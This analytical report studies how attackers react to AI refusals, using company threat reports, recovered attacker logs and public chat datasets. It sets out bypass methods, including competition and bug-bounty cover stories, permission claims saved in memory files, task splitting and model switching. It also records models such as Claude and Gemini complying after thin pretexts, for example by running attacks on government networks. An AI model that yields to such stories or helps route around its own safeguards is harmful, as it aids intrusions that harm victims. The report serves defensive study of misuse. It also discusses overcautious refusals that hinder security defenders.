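The closest figure to a total comes from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 cases of attackers using or trying to use AI, and list the Gemini data among their sources. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) give the same figure and say it draws on data from Google Threat Intelligence Group.

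Neither publication reports how many of the 12,000 cases came from Gemini, or how many involved a jailbreak prompt or a refusal. Dividing Google's "handful" by 12,000 would at best give a rough idea of how rarely attackers used public jailbreak prompts, and would not show how often those prompts worked.

### Google's interest in the result

Google was judging its own safeguards, and it had political as well as commercial reasons to want a good result. It released the report on the same day as a set of recommendations for policymakers (*AI and security*, 2025). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, cited the findings in *AI and the future of national security* as evidence that "the defenders are still ahead — for now". He then asked the US government for helpful export policies and faster purchasing of AI and cloud services.

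Google also made a stronger claim after the report. In February, Venables and Kiel (2025) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Gemini's safeguards had prevented attackers from using Google's AI for more disruptive purposes. That would be true only if the attackers could have done more without the safeguards, and the models of the time may not have been capable enough to help them do so. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought that current language models were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities on their own. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, it solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest.

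Delamotte and Sergey Shykevich, of the security company Check Point, told TechTarget that Google's account broadly matched what they had seen. But they were talking about how attackers used AI in general, and neither had access to the Gemini conversations. Nobody outside Google appears to have checked whether the jailbreaks failed.

Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described a later Google report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. The same caution applies to the whole series, although Google has disclosed at least one failure. In November 2025, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that an attacker had used a cover story to get help that Gemini had first refused.

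## Attackers who came back with a cover story: company reports since November 2025

Google described two attackers who continued after a refusal in its report of November 5, 2025, nine months after publishing its account of an abandoned session. Both attackers reframed the request by giving Gemini a respectable reason for it.

### The security competition

The first attacker, which Google links to China, used Gemini for several parts of its hacking campaigns, including writing bait messages and building tools to steal data. When it asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on an already compromised system, Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which players practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose. Gemini responded with information that the attacker could misuse to exploit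 the system.

The attacker mainly changed the stated reason for asking. The first request appeared to concern a real break-in, and the second a game in which breaking in is the goal. Google doesn't print either request in full, so it isn't clear how much else changed. The attacker may also have left out details that made the first request look suspicious.

The attacker went on to open many of its requests with the competition story, using it to get help with phishing, exploiting particular software and email services, and web shells, which are small programs hidden on a web server that let an attacker control it remotely. Google thinks the attacker learned from the first exchange, but this is an inference from the order of events. The attacker could have picked up the idea elsewhere, since a competition is an obvious excuse for asking about hacking. If it did learn from the exchange, it needed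 both the refusal, to learn that asking directly didn't work, and the answer, to learn which excuse did.

In Piet and colleagues' terms, the competition story is an exploit that works with many payloads, the kind they expected attackers to prefer. Unlike the prompts on JailbreakChat, it stayed private, so a detector trained on public jailbreak prompts might have had no similar examples in its training data. A sentence about a competition also looks much more ordinary than a page of instructions for playing DAN.

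A private template also makes the attacker harder to find in a log. If Gemini refuses an attacker once and then answers 20 requests that open with the same cover story, an analyst who searches for refusals will find only the refused request.

### The student and the author

In the second case, TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group also known as Muddy Water, used Gemini for research as it moved from public hacking tools to its own malware. When Gemini refused some of its requests, the group posed as a student finishing a university project, or as someone writing a paper or article on cybersecurity. Google doesn't say which requests Gemini answered after that, so the case is evidence that attackers reframe refused requests, but not of how well reframing works.

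After the first refusal, the group kept using Gemini and asked for help with a script. The script contained its encryption key and the address of a server the group used to control its malware. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign, and might not have learned it if the group had left after the first refusal.

### Why Google can't simply refuse more

After both cases, Google disabled the attackers' accounts and other assets. Google DeepMind then strengthened the classifiers and the model so that Gemini would refuse similar requests. Google reports no before-and-after test, so readers can't tell how many attackers these changes would stop or how many harmless requests they would block.

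The second number matters because, as Google points out, the competition prompts would have been harmless coming from a real competitor. A filter that checks only the message can't distinguish an attacker from a competitor who uses the same wording. That requires other information, such as the account's history or its links to known attackers.

Even a filter with access to account information may block mostly innocent people. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a security competition, and ten of them are attackers. Refusing everyone stops the ten but turns away 9,990 competitors. Now suppose the filter flags 90% of the attackers and only 1% of the competitors. It blocks nine attackers and about 100 competitors, so about 92% of the people it blocks are innocent. Some of the nine attackers will also come back with a different story.

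In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic takes a similar view of advanced biology, where the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. It argues that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical areas, and that vetting users is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. OpenAI applies the same idea when it treats flagged users more strictly.

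### Expert personas

Google's next reports describe attackers who gave Gemini a false story, but they don't mention an earlier refusal. According to the report of February 12, 2026, the Chinese group APT31 told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert and claimed to be a researcher trying out a hacking tool. It then asked Gemini to analyse the results of security tests against specific US targets.

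APT31 may have started with a cover story because earlier requests had failed, or because it had read that cover stories work. It may also have wanted better answers, since ordinary users often tell chatbots to act as experts too. A study of only what users do after a refusal would miss this case, even if the group had adopted its story because of a refusal months earlier.

The same report describes UNC795, another Chinese group, which used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop tools for break-ins. Gemini refused its attempts to create things that broke Google's rules. The group may have abandoned individual requests, or even sessions, but it kept using Gemini for other work.

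In May 2026, Google reported that UNC2814 had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while the group looked for vulnerabilities in router software and a file-transfer system. Google doesn't say whether Gemini would have refused without the persona. It calls the technique "persona-driven jailbreaking", but in February it had described APT31's expert persona as a highly structured approach to prompting. A count of jailbreak attempts across these reports would therefore rise partly because Google changed the label.

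As with the earlier requests for webcam code, sending many similar prompts doesn't necessarily mean an attacker is retrying after a refusal. The North Korean group APT45 sent Gemini thousands of similar prompts to go through known software vulnerabilities and check whether published attacks on them worked, and Google doesn't mention any refusals.

Google's general statements about jailbreaks don't imply that Gemini's safeguards always held. In February, Google said it had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models by tracked state-backed groups or information operations during 2025. In May, it said attackers had not yet achieved a breakthrough in bypassing the core security logic of such models. Yet in 2025 an attacker got Gemini to help by telling it a false story about a competition. Google's statements are consistent with that case only if a "direct attack" or a "breakthrough" means something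 more technical than lying about one's reasons.

### What refused users did with Claude

Anthropic's September 10, 2026 report describes more cases than Google's in which the model refused at first. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda and weapons development. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they show what determined users can do after a refusal but not how often users do it.

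| User | What Claude refused | What the user did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources | Not stated |
| Operator of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Several requests, including work on a document Claude had identified as political defamation | Negotiated milder wording | Kept building towards the same capability |
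| User linked to China's local security services | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Prompted Claude again | Got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control" |
| Iranian malware developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions | Built working parts of a surveillance toolkit |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Many requests for missile-guidance software | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions | Got some of the software |

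Only some of these users reframed their request by giving a new reason for it. The operator in the Malaysian case mostly rephrased. Anthropic doesn't say what, if anything, the Chinese user changed, and repeating the same request might have been enough.

The Iranian developer and the Yemeni engineers instead broke a forbidden project into pieces that looked like ordinary programming. No single message contained the whole task, so Claude had less reason to refuse. The developer's toolkit included a program that recorded keystrokes and a fake antivirus login page that stole passwords.

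About 10% of his openly malicious requests succeeded, but he still ended up with malware, so his success rate measured per person was 100%. A refusal rate can therefore be a poor guide to the outcome. Most of the requests that led to the malware looked harmless, so a count of jailbreak attempts would miss them.

Other users gave up the refused part and carried on with the rest. A China-based operator used Claude to find and recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale, but it translated replies from potential recruits and advised the operator during the conversations. Claude also refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian surveillance units, but its safeguards let through many of their requests for the software that did the profiling. In cases like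 these, an abandoned request in a log can be part of an operation that is otherwise going well.

### Taking the request elsewhere

The clearest case of switching models involves a company whose platform gave life scientists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus better at spreading and at evading the immune system. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

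Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform so that biology questions went straight to more permissive models. They tested the change with prompts that Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any of those prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developers had presented the work as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm.

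Once a platform works this way, Claude refuses less often even if the number of forbidden requests stays the same. Anthropic could mistake the drop for people losing interest. The scientists might not notice either, because they would get an answer and wouldn't have to decide what to do after a refusal.

Switching can also mean moving to a weaker model from the same company. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, all on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic credits its classifiers with keeping the work off its stronger models, though it doesn't describe a specific refusal that prompted the move. It estimates that the help was mostly clerical, and the answers were probably worse than a stronger model would have given.

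Attackers have found ways to reduce the effect of account bans. Google saw the Chinese group UNC6201 try to use a public script that automatically registers paid AI accounts and then cancels them. Another Chinese group, UNC5673, used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection, so if one company bans an account, the group can still use the others.

Pooling also makes the number of accounts a poor measure of the number of people. Anthropic found one propagandist in Bangladesh using 29 accounts, and one account that a reseller had shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers. If Claude refused one of the reseller's customers and another then sent an unrelated request, the log would appear to show one person changing the subject.

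Some attackers use other people's accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account. The hacktivist's traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. Google describes a thriving black market in stolen keys.

Some services resell access to a jailbroken model to customers who don't want to deal with refusals at all. Xanthorox was advertised as a custom AI for hackers that ran on its own servers. Google found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts and projects it had identified. Customers of such a service supply only the payload, and the seller has to keep the jailbreak working. Google doesn't say how many people used Xanthorox or how often Gemini refused its requests.

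Buyers may not know which model refused them. Anthropic found a group selling cheap access to "Claude" that secretly sent customers' messages to a different model and stole their login details. It also found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. A user who compared Kimi with Claude during that time might have received Claude's answers from both.

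AI companies sometimes warn one another about users. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to its service, apparently to run a covert political campaign in Kenya. The tip led Anthropic to an account that was using Claude to write batches of 50 political posts designed to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic doesn't say whether OpenAI's models had refused this person or OpenAI had banned them, so it isn't known why they used Claude.

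### How much has changed since January 2025

The November 2025 competition case is good evidence that at least one attacker found a cover story that worked and kept using it, but much weaker evidence that attackers in general have become more persistent. Novices in the study by Yu and colleagues had already used reframing with GPT-3.5, so the tactic was not new in 2025.

Attackers have more reason to persist now because the models can do more for them. In 2024 they mostly asked Gemini for help with ordinary tasks, and one group that gave up on getting a tool from it could easily have found that tool elsewhere. By 2026, Anthropic was describing operators who had Claude carry out parts of a break-in and stole data within hours. These operators would probably give up less easily than someone who wanted a short script, although neither Google nor Anthropic has tested this.

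The later reports also go beyond the Gemini web app to cover programming interfaces and agents that keep written instructions from one session to the next. Anthropic found propagandists reusing the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. If an attacker saved a cover story in such a file, the model would receive it at the start of every session, before it had refused anything.

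Automation may matter more in future. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summarises Google's September 2026 report as finding that criminals and state-backed attackers increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks. Google's November report also discusses this shift. When a program sends the requests, its author has usually decided in advance what happens after a refusal. PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that Google found in June 2025, sent Gemini a fixed prompt asking for code to hide it from antivirus software. It called the latest stable version of a Gemini model, so an update could make the prompt stop working, much as an update to GPT-3.5 disabled many public prompts in 2023. The biology platform, however, could send a refused request to another model in moments.

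The largest uncertainty comes from how companies select cases to report. Google's January 2025 report tried to describe how known groups used Gemini in general, and mentioned jailbreaks as a small part of that. Anthropic's 2026 report is a selection of striking cases. Analysts are more likely to write about an attacker who returns with a false identity, a second account and a rival company's model than about a user who leaves after a refusal. Such reports would therefore contain many persistent attackers even if nearly everyone else stopped at the first refusal.

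## Prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers

Logs recovered from an attacker's own computer can show one person moving from one company's model to another's. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, found in a collection of such logs.

The logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. These are mostly coding agents, which let a model read files, write code and run commands on the user's computer, and they keep a history of what the user typed. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the logs online through their own security mistakes. Most used closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run.

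An attacker used Claude against the Mexican government, and Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the conversations exposed online. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the attacker claimed to be looking for security flaws for a reward. Claude objected to instructions to delete logs, because honest testers have to document their work. The attacker then changed approach, and Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

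When Claude ran into problems or needed more information, the attacker turned to ChatGPT. Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the networks and avoiding detection. OpenAI says its models refused the attempts the company identified. Both accounts could be true if they describe different requests. Anthropic and OpenAI each had records of only their own model's part in the operation, so neither could tell that one person was using both.

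The attacker used both Claude and ChatGPT, but may not have switched between them because of a refusal. ChatGPT seems to have served as a second adviser, and the attacker may never have shown it a request that Claude had refused.

### Three refusals and what followed

The clearest example of switching in the Talos logs comes from a Spanish-speaking actor who attacked Telegram Mini Apps, small programs that run inside the messaging service. The actor had built an autonomous agent with memory and standing instructions and given it the persona of a criminal hacker. When the actor asked for help finding vulnerabilities in one of the apps, the model refused.

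The attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade the first model, then switched to an unrestricted model, one without working refusals. People make many of these by altering open-weight models, which anyone can download, to remove their refusals.

The new model did the work quickly. The actor first guided it through several apps, then let it work through a list of targets by itself. In at least one case, it copied an app's database, which held details of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

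The company behind the first model would have seen a long argument followed by silence, much like the session that Google described as abandoned.

Biasini presents the case as showing the difference between restricted and unrestricted models. The persona may also have mattered. This attacker had told the agent that it was a criminal, whereas others in the study told their models that they had permission. The first model might have helped if the attacker had told it a different story.

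The operator of a denial-of-service tool also argued with a model that objected, but the refusal made little difference because the operator already had the basic tool. An analyst who searched this log for refusals would find what looked like a blocked attack, and would have to read the earlier messages to see how much help the operator had already received.

A late refusal isn't necessarily a mistake, because the first pieces of such a tool may look like ordinary network programming, and its purpose may become obvious only when the user asks for improvements. But a refusal at that point withholds only what the user doesn't already have.

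In the third case, the model objected to a bulk-mail operator's request, then complied after the operator added a one-sentence claim that it couldn't verify. The operator did persist, but adding one sentence takes very little effort. This refusal may simply have been easier to reverse than the one faced by the group that left Gemini in 2024.

Some attackers also started a new session partway through a task to get around a model's restrictions, according to Axios. Logs on their machines show that they continued the task in the new session after abandoning the first.

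### Permission claimed in advance

A Russian-speaking fraudster avoided repeating the same argument by using an AI assistant's memory, a set of notes that the software adds to every new session. In the notes, the fraudster claimed to be a security tester whose targets had all given their approval, and told the model not to refuse or ask questions.

The main project was a chatbot for tricking people out of cryptocurrency, with instructions never to reveal that it was an AI. Biasini considers the stored claim more durable than persuading the model again each time. It is unclear how much the claim helped, because the model might have done the same work without it. Anthropic saw propagandists reuse instruction files in much the same way.

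A second set of recovered logs suggests that refusals can become rare when an attacker claims permission from the start. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security research group OALABS, describes more than 1,000 sessions from a server that an attacker had broken into and used as a base. The server's owner downloaded the attacker's files and shared them with OALABS. The files documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

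This attacker presented every request as part of an authorised test. Across those sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 produced nine policy violations (notices that a request has broken the provider's rules) and GPT-5.2-Codex produced one. After a violation, the attacker reworded the request in milder language and further emphasised the supposed permission. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* says this worked in most cases.

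Most of the violations came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. Both models often identified this as something a genuine security test wouldn't include. As with the denial-of-service tool, the refusals came after the models had done much of the damage. The attacker eventually got a list of strategies, including extortion and selling the data, though the logs don't show whether he made any money.

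Ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions means fewer than 1% of sessions had one. The refusal rate could be higher, because if the count covers only formal notices, it leaves out requests that a model turned down in ordinary conversation. The attacker had also stolen his copy of Claude Code from a web developer, whose old sessions were still in it. If the total includes any of those, violations would look rarer than they were in the attacks.

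OALABS researchers also ran into several policy violations when they used Claude to build a tool for analysing the logs, even though they were only studying the attack. The attacker had learned to describe his work in a way that Claude usually accepted.

The Talos study also covers the operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks without human supervision. They avoided refusals by splitting each operation among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole plan. Biasini found little or no sign of refusals, and the files contained evidence of a series of successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia. The Iranian developer in Anthropic's report had split his malware into smaller requests across several sessions, but in Hephaestus the division was built into the software.

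### When the model asked for proof

The models more often refused novices who said they were hunting for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The models often asked them for proof of permission, such as a link to the company's bounty programme or a written description of what they could test. In one case the model agreed to confirm suspected flaws without changing anything, but refused to alter the company's live systems even for a bug bounty.

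Some of the novices got further just by repeating that the work was for a bounty. According to Biasini, this worked even for a request to plant a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get back into a system. A real bounty programme would be very unlikely to allow a backdoor.

The model cooperated much more readily with an apparently legitimate researcher in the same study, and helped document more than 40 findings. The researcher's instructions listed the systems the company had opened to testing, those that were off limits and the payment for each kind of flaw. A detailed list is better evidence of permission than a bare claim, but an attacker could write one too. A link to a public programme is more useful, because the model may be able to check it.

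The models didn't consistently ask for proof of authorisation. One operator, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker whose logs contained 64 sessions, asked the model to run an attack program against a live website. The model refused and asked for written authorisation. It also refused to make a fake human-resources form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, password attacks and attempts to get around a website's defences followed a brief claim to own the site or server.

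Some evidence suggests that this operator was a genuine security consultant. The files included test spreadsheets and a report attributed to a security company, and some of the work took place on a test system. But the operator also acknowledged that one server didn't belong to the target of the test, and later sessions show password attacks on that server. A model given only one of those later sessions would not have had the admission in its context.

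A Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly presented the work as a capture-the-flag competition, the story that had worked on Gemini. The targets seemed to be real services, including platforms with live surveillance-camera footage. The model found recordings that anyone could access without an account, some almost a day long, and built a player for them.

Some attacks failed even though the model complied. The same operator later had the model try to take over a server, but the model couldn't get the attack program to work. The Brazilian operator's model tried about 1.9 million passwords in one attack without logging in once.

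### Why these attackers rarely needed public jailbreak prompts

The Talos study mainly found that simple claims were usually enough to get around safeguards. Biasini found no sophisticated encoding or tricks, and says this was true across models and platforms. Attackers mostly claimed to have permission, but they also told stories about competitions, split up tasks and started new sessions.

An attacker who can get help by adding one sentence that claims permission has little reason to search a forum for a jailbreak prompt, check whether it still works and paste in a page of text that a filter may recognise. By late 2023, many public prompts made GPT-3.5 less likely to answer a question than if the question was asked on its own. A short claim of permission avoids this problem because security professionals make the same claim every day.

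The attackers may still have copied the idea of claiming permission, since such advice is easy to pass on and each person can word it differently. Comparing the logs with a collection such as JailbreakHub would therefore find pasted prompts but would probably miss loose imitations like those Yu and colleagues saw.

The finding probably doesn't apply equally to every forbidden subject. Attackers and security testers do much the same work, and permission can make that work legal, but claiming permission to defraud a pensioner would make little sense. The violations in the OALABS logs fit this pattern. Most came when the attacker moved from breaking in to profiting from the stolen data, where his cover story made the least sense. People whose requests have no legitimate version may still have more use for public jailbreak prompts.

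### How far the evidence goes

Talos doesn't say how many attackers, sessions, requests or refusals it examined. Its statement that most attackers could persuade the models is therefore a judgement by people who read the logs. Without those totals, readers can't calculate a success rate or the share of refused attackers who argued, switched or stopped. Like the company reports, these case studies probably leave out most people who stopped at the first refusal.

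The logs come only from attackers who failed to protect their files. Some of them were technically skilled, but more cautious attackers may behave differently. For example, they may worry more about account bans and so turn to private models earlier.

Even a complete log covers only one computer, so it would miss an attacker who gave up on Claude Code and asked another chatbot on a phone. A log also doesn't prove that AI built everything else on the machine. Talos found AI sessions throughout the servers of a Turkish-speaking operator who was secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but the conversations didn't directly connect the AI to the mining software.

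Coding agents also differ from the web chat that Google studied in 2024. One instruction can set off a long series of actions, and people divide their work into sessions in very different ways. The figures for the Mexican case come from Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*, and the others from the Talos study:

| Operator | Sessions | Commands or other actions | Average per session |
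|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Portuguese-speaking tester | 64 | more than 500 | about 8 |
| Attacker on the Mexican government | 34 | 5,317 | about 156 |
| Chinese-speaking operator | 2 | more than 4,200 | about 2,100 |

The attacker in Mexico typed 1,088 prompts, each leading to an average of about five commands. A web-chat user has to decide what to do after almost every answer, but someone using an agent may need a cover story to work only once before the agent works for hours. How often people argue with a coding agent is therefore a poor guide to how often they argue with a chatbot.

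The logs may also be a poor guide to how current models behave. The attacker in the OALABS logs used models at least one generation behind the best available at the time. OALABS thinks this may have made them more willing to help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models, and GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests than its predecessor did. None of the recovered logs shows whether a simple claim of permission would work as well now.

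Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It could benefit if companies follow the advice Biasini gave Axios, which was to build their own protections rather than trust the safeguards in AI models. The case studies contain many details that would be hard to invent, but Talos chose which cases to publish and how to describe them.

Three weeks after Talos published its study of attackers' logs, Bianco (2026) warned in *The safety penalty*, on the same company's blog, that leading models were becoming too restrictive for security teams responding to live attacks. A model can be both too restrictive and too permissive if it relies heavily on how a request sounds. It can refuse a defender who pastes in real malware and help an attacker who claims to be running a test.

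The OALABS researchers openly oppose further restrictions on security testing, having had their own legitimate requests refused. They also expect attackers to move to less restrictive models, so the restrictions would mostly inconvenience defenders.

### Cheap open models and resold access

How easily an attacker can switch models depends on the price and quality of the alternatives. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI*, an undated analysis by a security company, found unrestricted models offered to criminals at prices ranging from free to $990 a month. About 70% were open-source models fine-tuned to produce malicious content, and the other 30% were modified public models with built-in jailbreak prompts.

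BI.ZONE tested the most popular of these models and found that none could produce a finished hacking tool. Important parts of even the best scripts were broken or only half worked. The Spanish-speaking actor got much better results, but also guided the model closely at first and used an agent system built around it. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other tasks. However, open models have also improved quickly, and BI.ZONE's test is undated, so it may cover models that attackers no longer use.

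On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. It attributed the falling cost of these attacks to ready-made hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

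An open model may refuse requests as released, but its user can alter it or switch to a version that doesn't, and no provider can close the user's account. A reseller usually passes requests on to a commercial model, which can still refuse them, but the provider sees the reseller's account and may ban that instead of the buyer's.

The agency was describing cost and availability, which doesn't show that attackers moved to these models because other models had refused their requests. Some may have chosen them for the price. Attackers who start on an unrestricted model never get a refusal, and commercial providers can't count their requests when measuring success rates.

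## Jailbreak attempts in public collections of conversations

Public collections of chatbot conversations include people who left after one refusal, who are mostly missing from company reports and recovered logs. Researchers usually rely on two of these collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Who used the two services

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. The published records include the time, the model, the user's country and a hashed internet address, a code that stays the same for one address without revealing it.

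A hashed address does not reliably identify a user, because some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation and people in the same home or office often share one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used a longer version of WildChat that runs to July 2025. After some filtering, the dataset had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or fewer than 1.4 per address. The study also found huge spikes in traffic that did not look like conversation, and it advises caution about any result that depends on identifying users.

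LMSYS-Chat-1M is even harder to use for this purpose. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected its one million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023, from a free website where visitors could chat with one model or compare two. They counted 210,479 IP addresses but didn't publish them or say when each conversation took place, so outside researchers can't tell whether two conversations came from the same person or which came first.

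Many visitors to that website came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which hostile and explicit prompts tend to come early. Users of both services had no account to lose, which probably made them bolder than users of ChatGPT. But a careful criminal would avoid a website that publishes its users' conversations.

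### Toxic language as a sign of jailbreaking

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined these two collections with four smaller ones, for a total of 2,224,629 conversations. They used software to score the text for toxicity, which includes insults, threats and sexual content. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the chatbot scored above 0.5, as a failed jailbreak if only the user did, and as normal otherwise.

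This rule produced 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, which implies a success rate of

36,288 / (36,288 + 73,941) = 32.9%

It would be a mistake to read this as the share of jailbreak attempts that worked, because the rule measures the tone of a conversation and not whether the chatbot gave forbidden help. Some invented examples show how it can go wrong:

| Conversation | Label under the rule | Better description |
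|---|---|---|
| A user politely claims to be in a hacking competition and gets code for a real attack | Normal | Successful jailbreak |
| A user swears while asking for malware and gets it, with courteous instructions | Failed jailbreak | Successful jailbreak |
| A user asks for a foul-mouthed comedy sketch and gets one | Successful jailbreak | Ordinary request |
| A user insults the chatbot over a wrong answer and gets an apology | Failed jailbreak | Ordinary complaint |

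Both kinds of error are probably common. Most of the attackers in the Talos logs calmly claimed to have permission, so the rule would class their conversations as normal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found people in WildChat praising a model to encourage it to do something harmful. But 88.51% of the toxic user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool found in WildChat were sexual. Many of these presumably came from adults writing erotica, and if the model allowed this, they were not bypassing a safeguard.

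The rule also differs from the paper's own definition, which counts any conversation that produces harmful content as a jailbreak, whatever the user intended. A conversation in which a polite request gets a toxic answer fits this definition, but the rule labels it normal.

The choice of software also affects the results. Creo and colleagues used OpenAI's scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M and a tool called Detoxify for most of the other collections. When Zhao and colleagues ran both tools on WildChat, at least one flagged 10.46% of user messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both.

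Even with one tool and one rule, the result depends heavily on which models people used. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if OpenAI's tool flagged the user, and as a success if it flagged the model. Their counts for seven models include these:

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 7,083 | 6,721 | 94.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 15,925 | 13,463 | 84.5% |
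| GPT-4 | 368 | 109 | 29.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 831 | 53 | 6.4% |

Pooling the attempts on all seven models gives 82%, but averaging the seven models' rates gives 52%. The pooled figure is higher because 84% of the attempts were on the two Vicuna models, which had almost no safety training. One of them, Vicuna-13B, was the website's default model.

### Complexity and the fall in June 2023

Creo and colleagues mainly asked whether jailbreak attempts are more complex than ordinary conversation. They compared 103,981 conversations on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. The difference was negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons. The largest difference was in length. A successful jailbreak picked at random had about a 60% chance of being longer than a normal conversation, where 50% would mean no difference.

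They suggest that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become. A simpler explanation is that many of the conversations they labelled as jailbreaks were blunt or rude but contained no exploit. Users may also not have needed anything complicated. And when people copy prompts, the complexity of the text is a poor measure of the sender's skill, because a long prompt is as easy to paste as a short one.

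In WildChat, the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way, while users' messages hardly changed. Creo and colleagues attribute this to model updates, as do Zhao and colleagues, who point to one that OpenAI released on June 27.

That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that jailbreak prompts stopped working in June. In Shen and colleagues' tests, success rates on GPT-3.5 fell sharply only with the November version. The June update may mainly have changed how the model handled sexual requests, which dominate the toxic messages in WildChat. The mix of models also changed just afterwards, because the WildChat researchers suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October to save money.

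### Finding copied prompts in the logs

Piet and colleagues had to simulate copying from votes, but WildChat contains direct evidence of it. Zhao and colleagues found that many of its jailbreak prompts were exact copies of texts circulating online. They counted how often users sent the seven most prominent ones, of which these four were the most used:

| Prompt | Times used | Users (by address) | Uses per user | Answers flagged as toxic |
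|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.8% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.8% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.3% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.9% |

The DAN prompt had the most users and the lowest rate of toxic answers. This may be because OpenAI worked hardest to block the best-known prompt. But people may also have used it for requests that weren't sexual, where the tools might not flag even a harmful answer.

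A search for exact copies of public jailbreak prompts misses the ones that users have edited. A better method would be to remove the payload from each prompt, compare the rest with public prompts whose dates are known, and have a person check the near matches.

Suppose two readers use the same 200-word preamble to get the library's chatbot to reveal an ending, and each adds a different 100-word question about a book. Only two thirds of their messages are the same, but removing the questions makes the messages identical.

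*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does much of the work of comparing messages with public jailbreak prompts. It converts each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measures how close this is to each of 666 public jailbreak prompts, and shows the five closest. It also highlights shared passages, so that a researcher can tell a copied prompt from one that only has a similar theme. But because the tool compares whole messages, it can miss a copied exploit when the message also contains a long payload.

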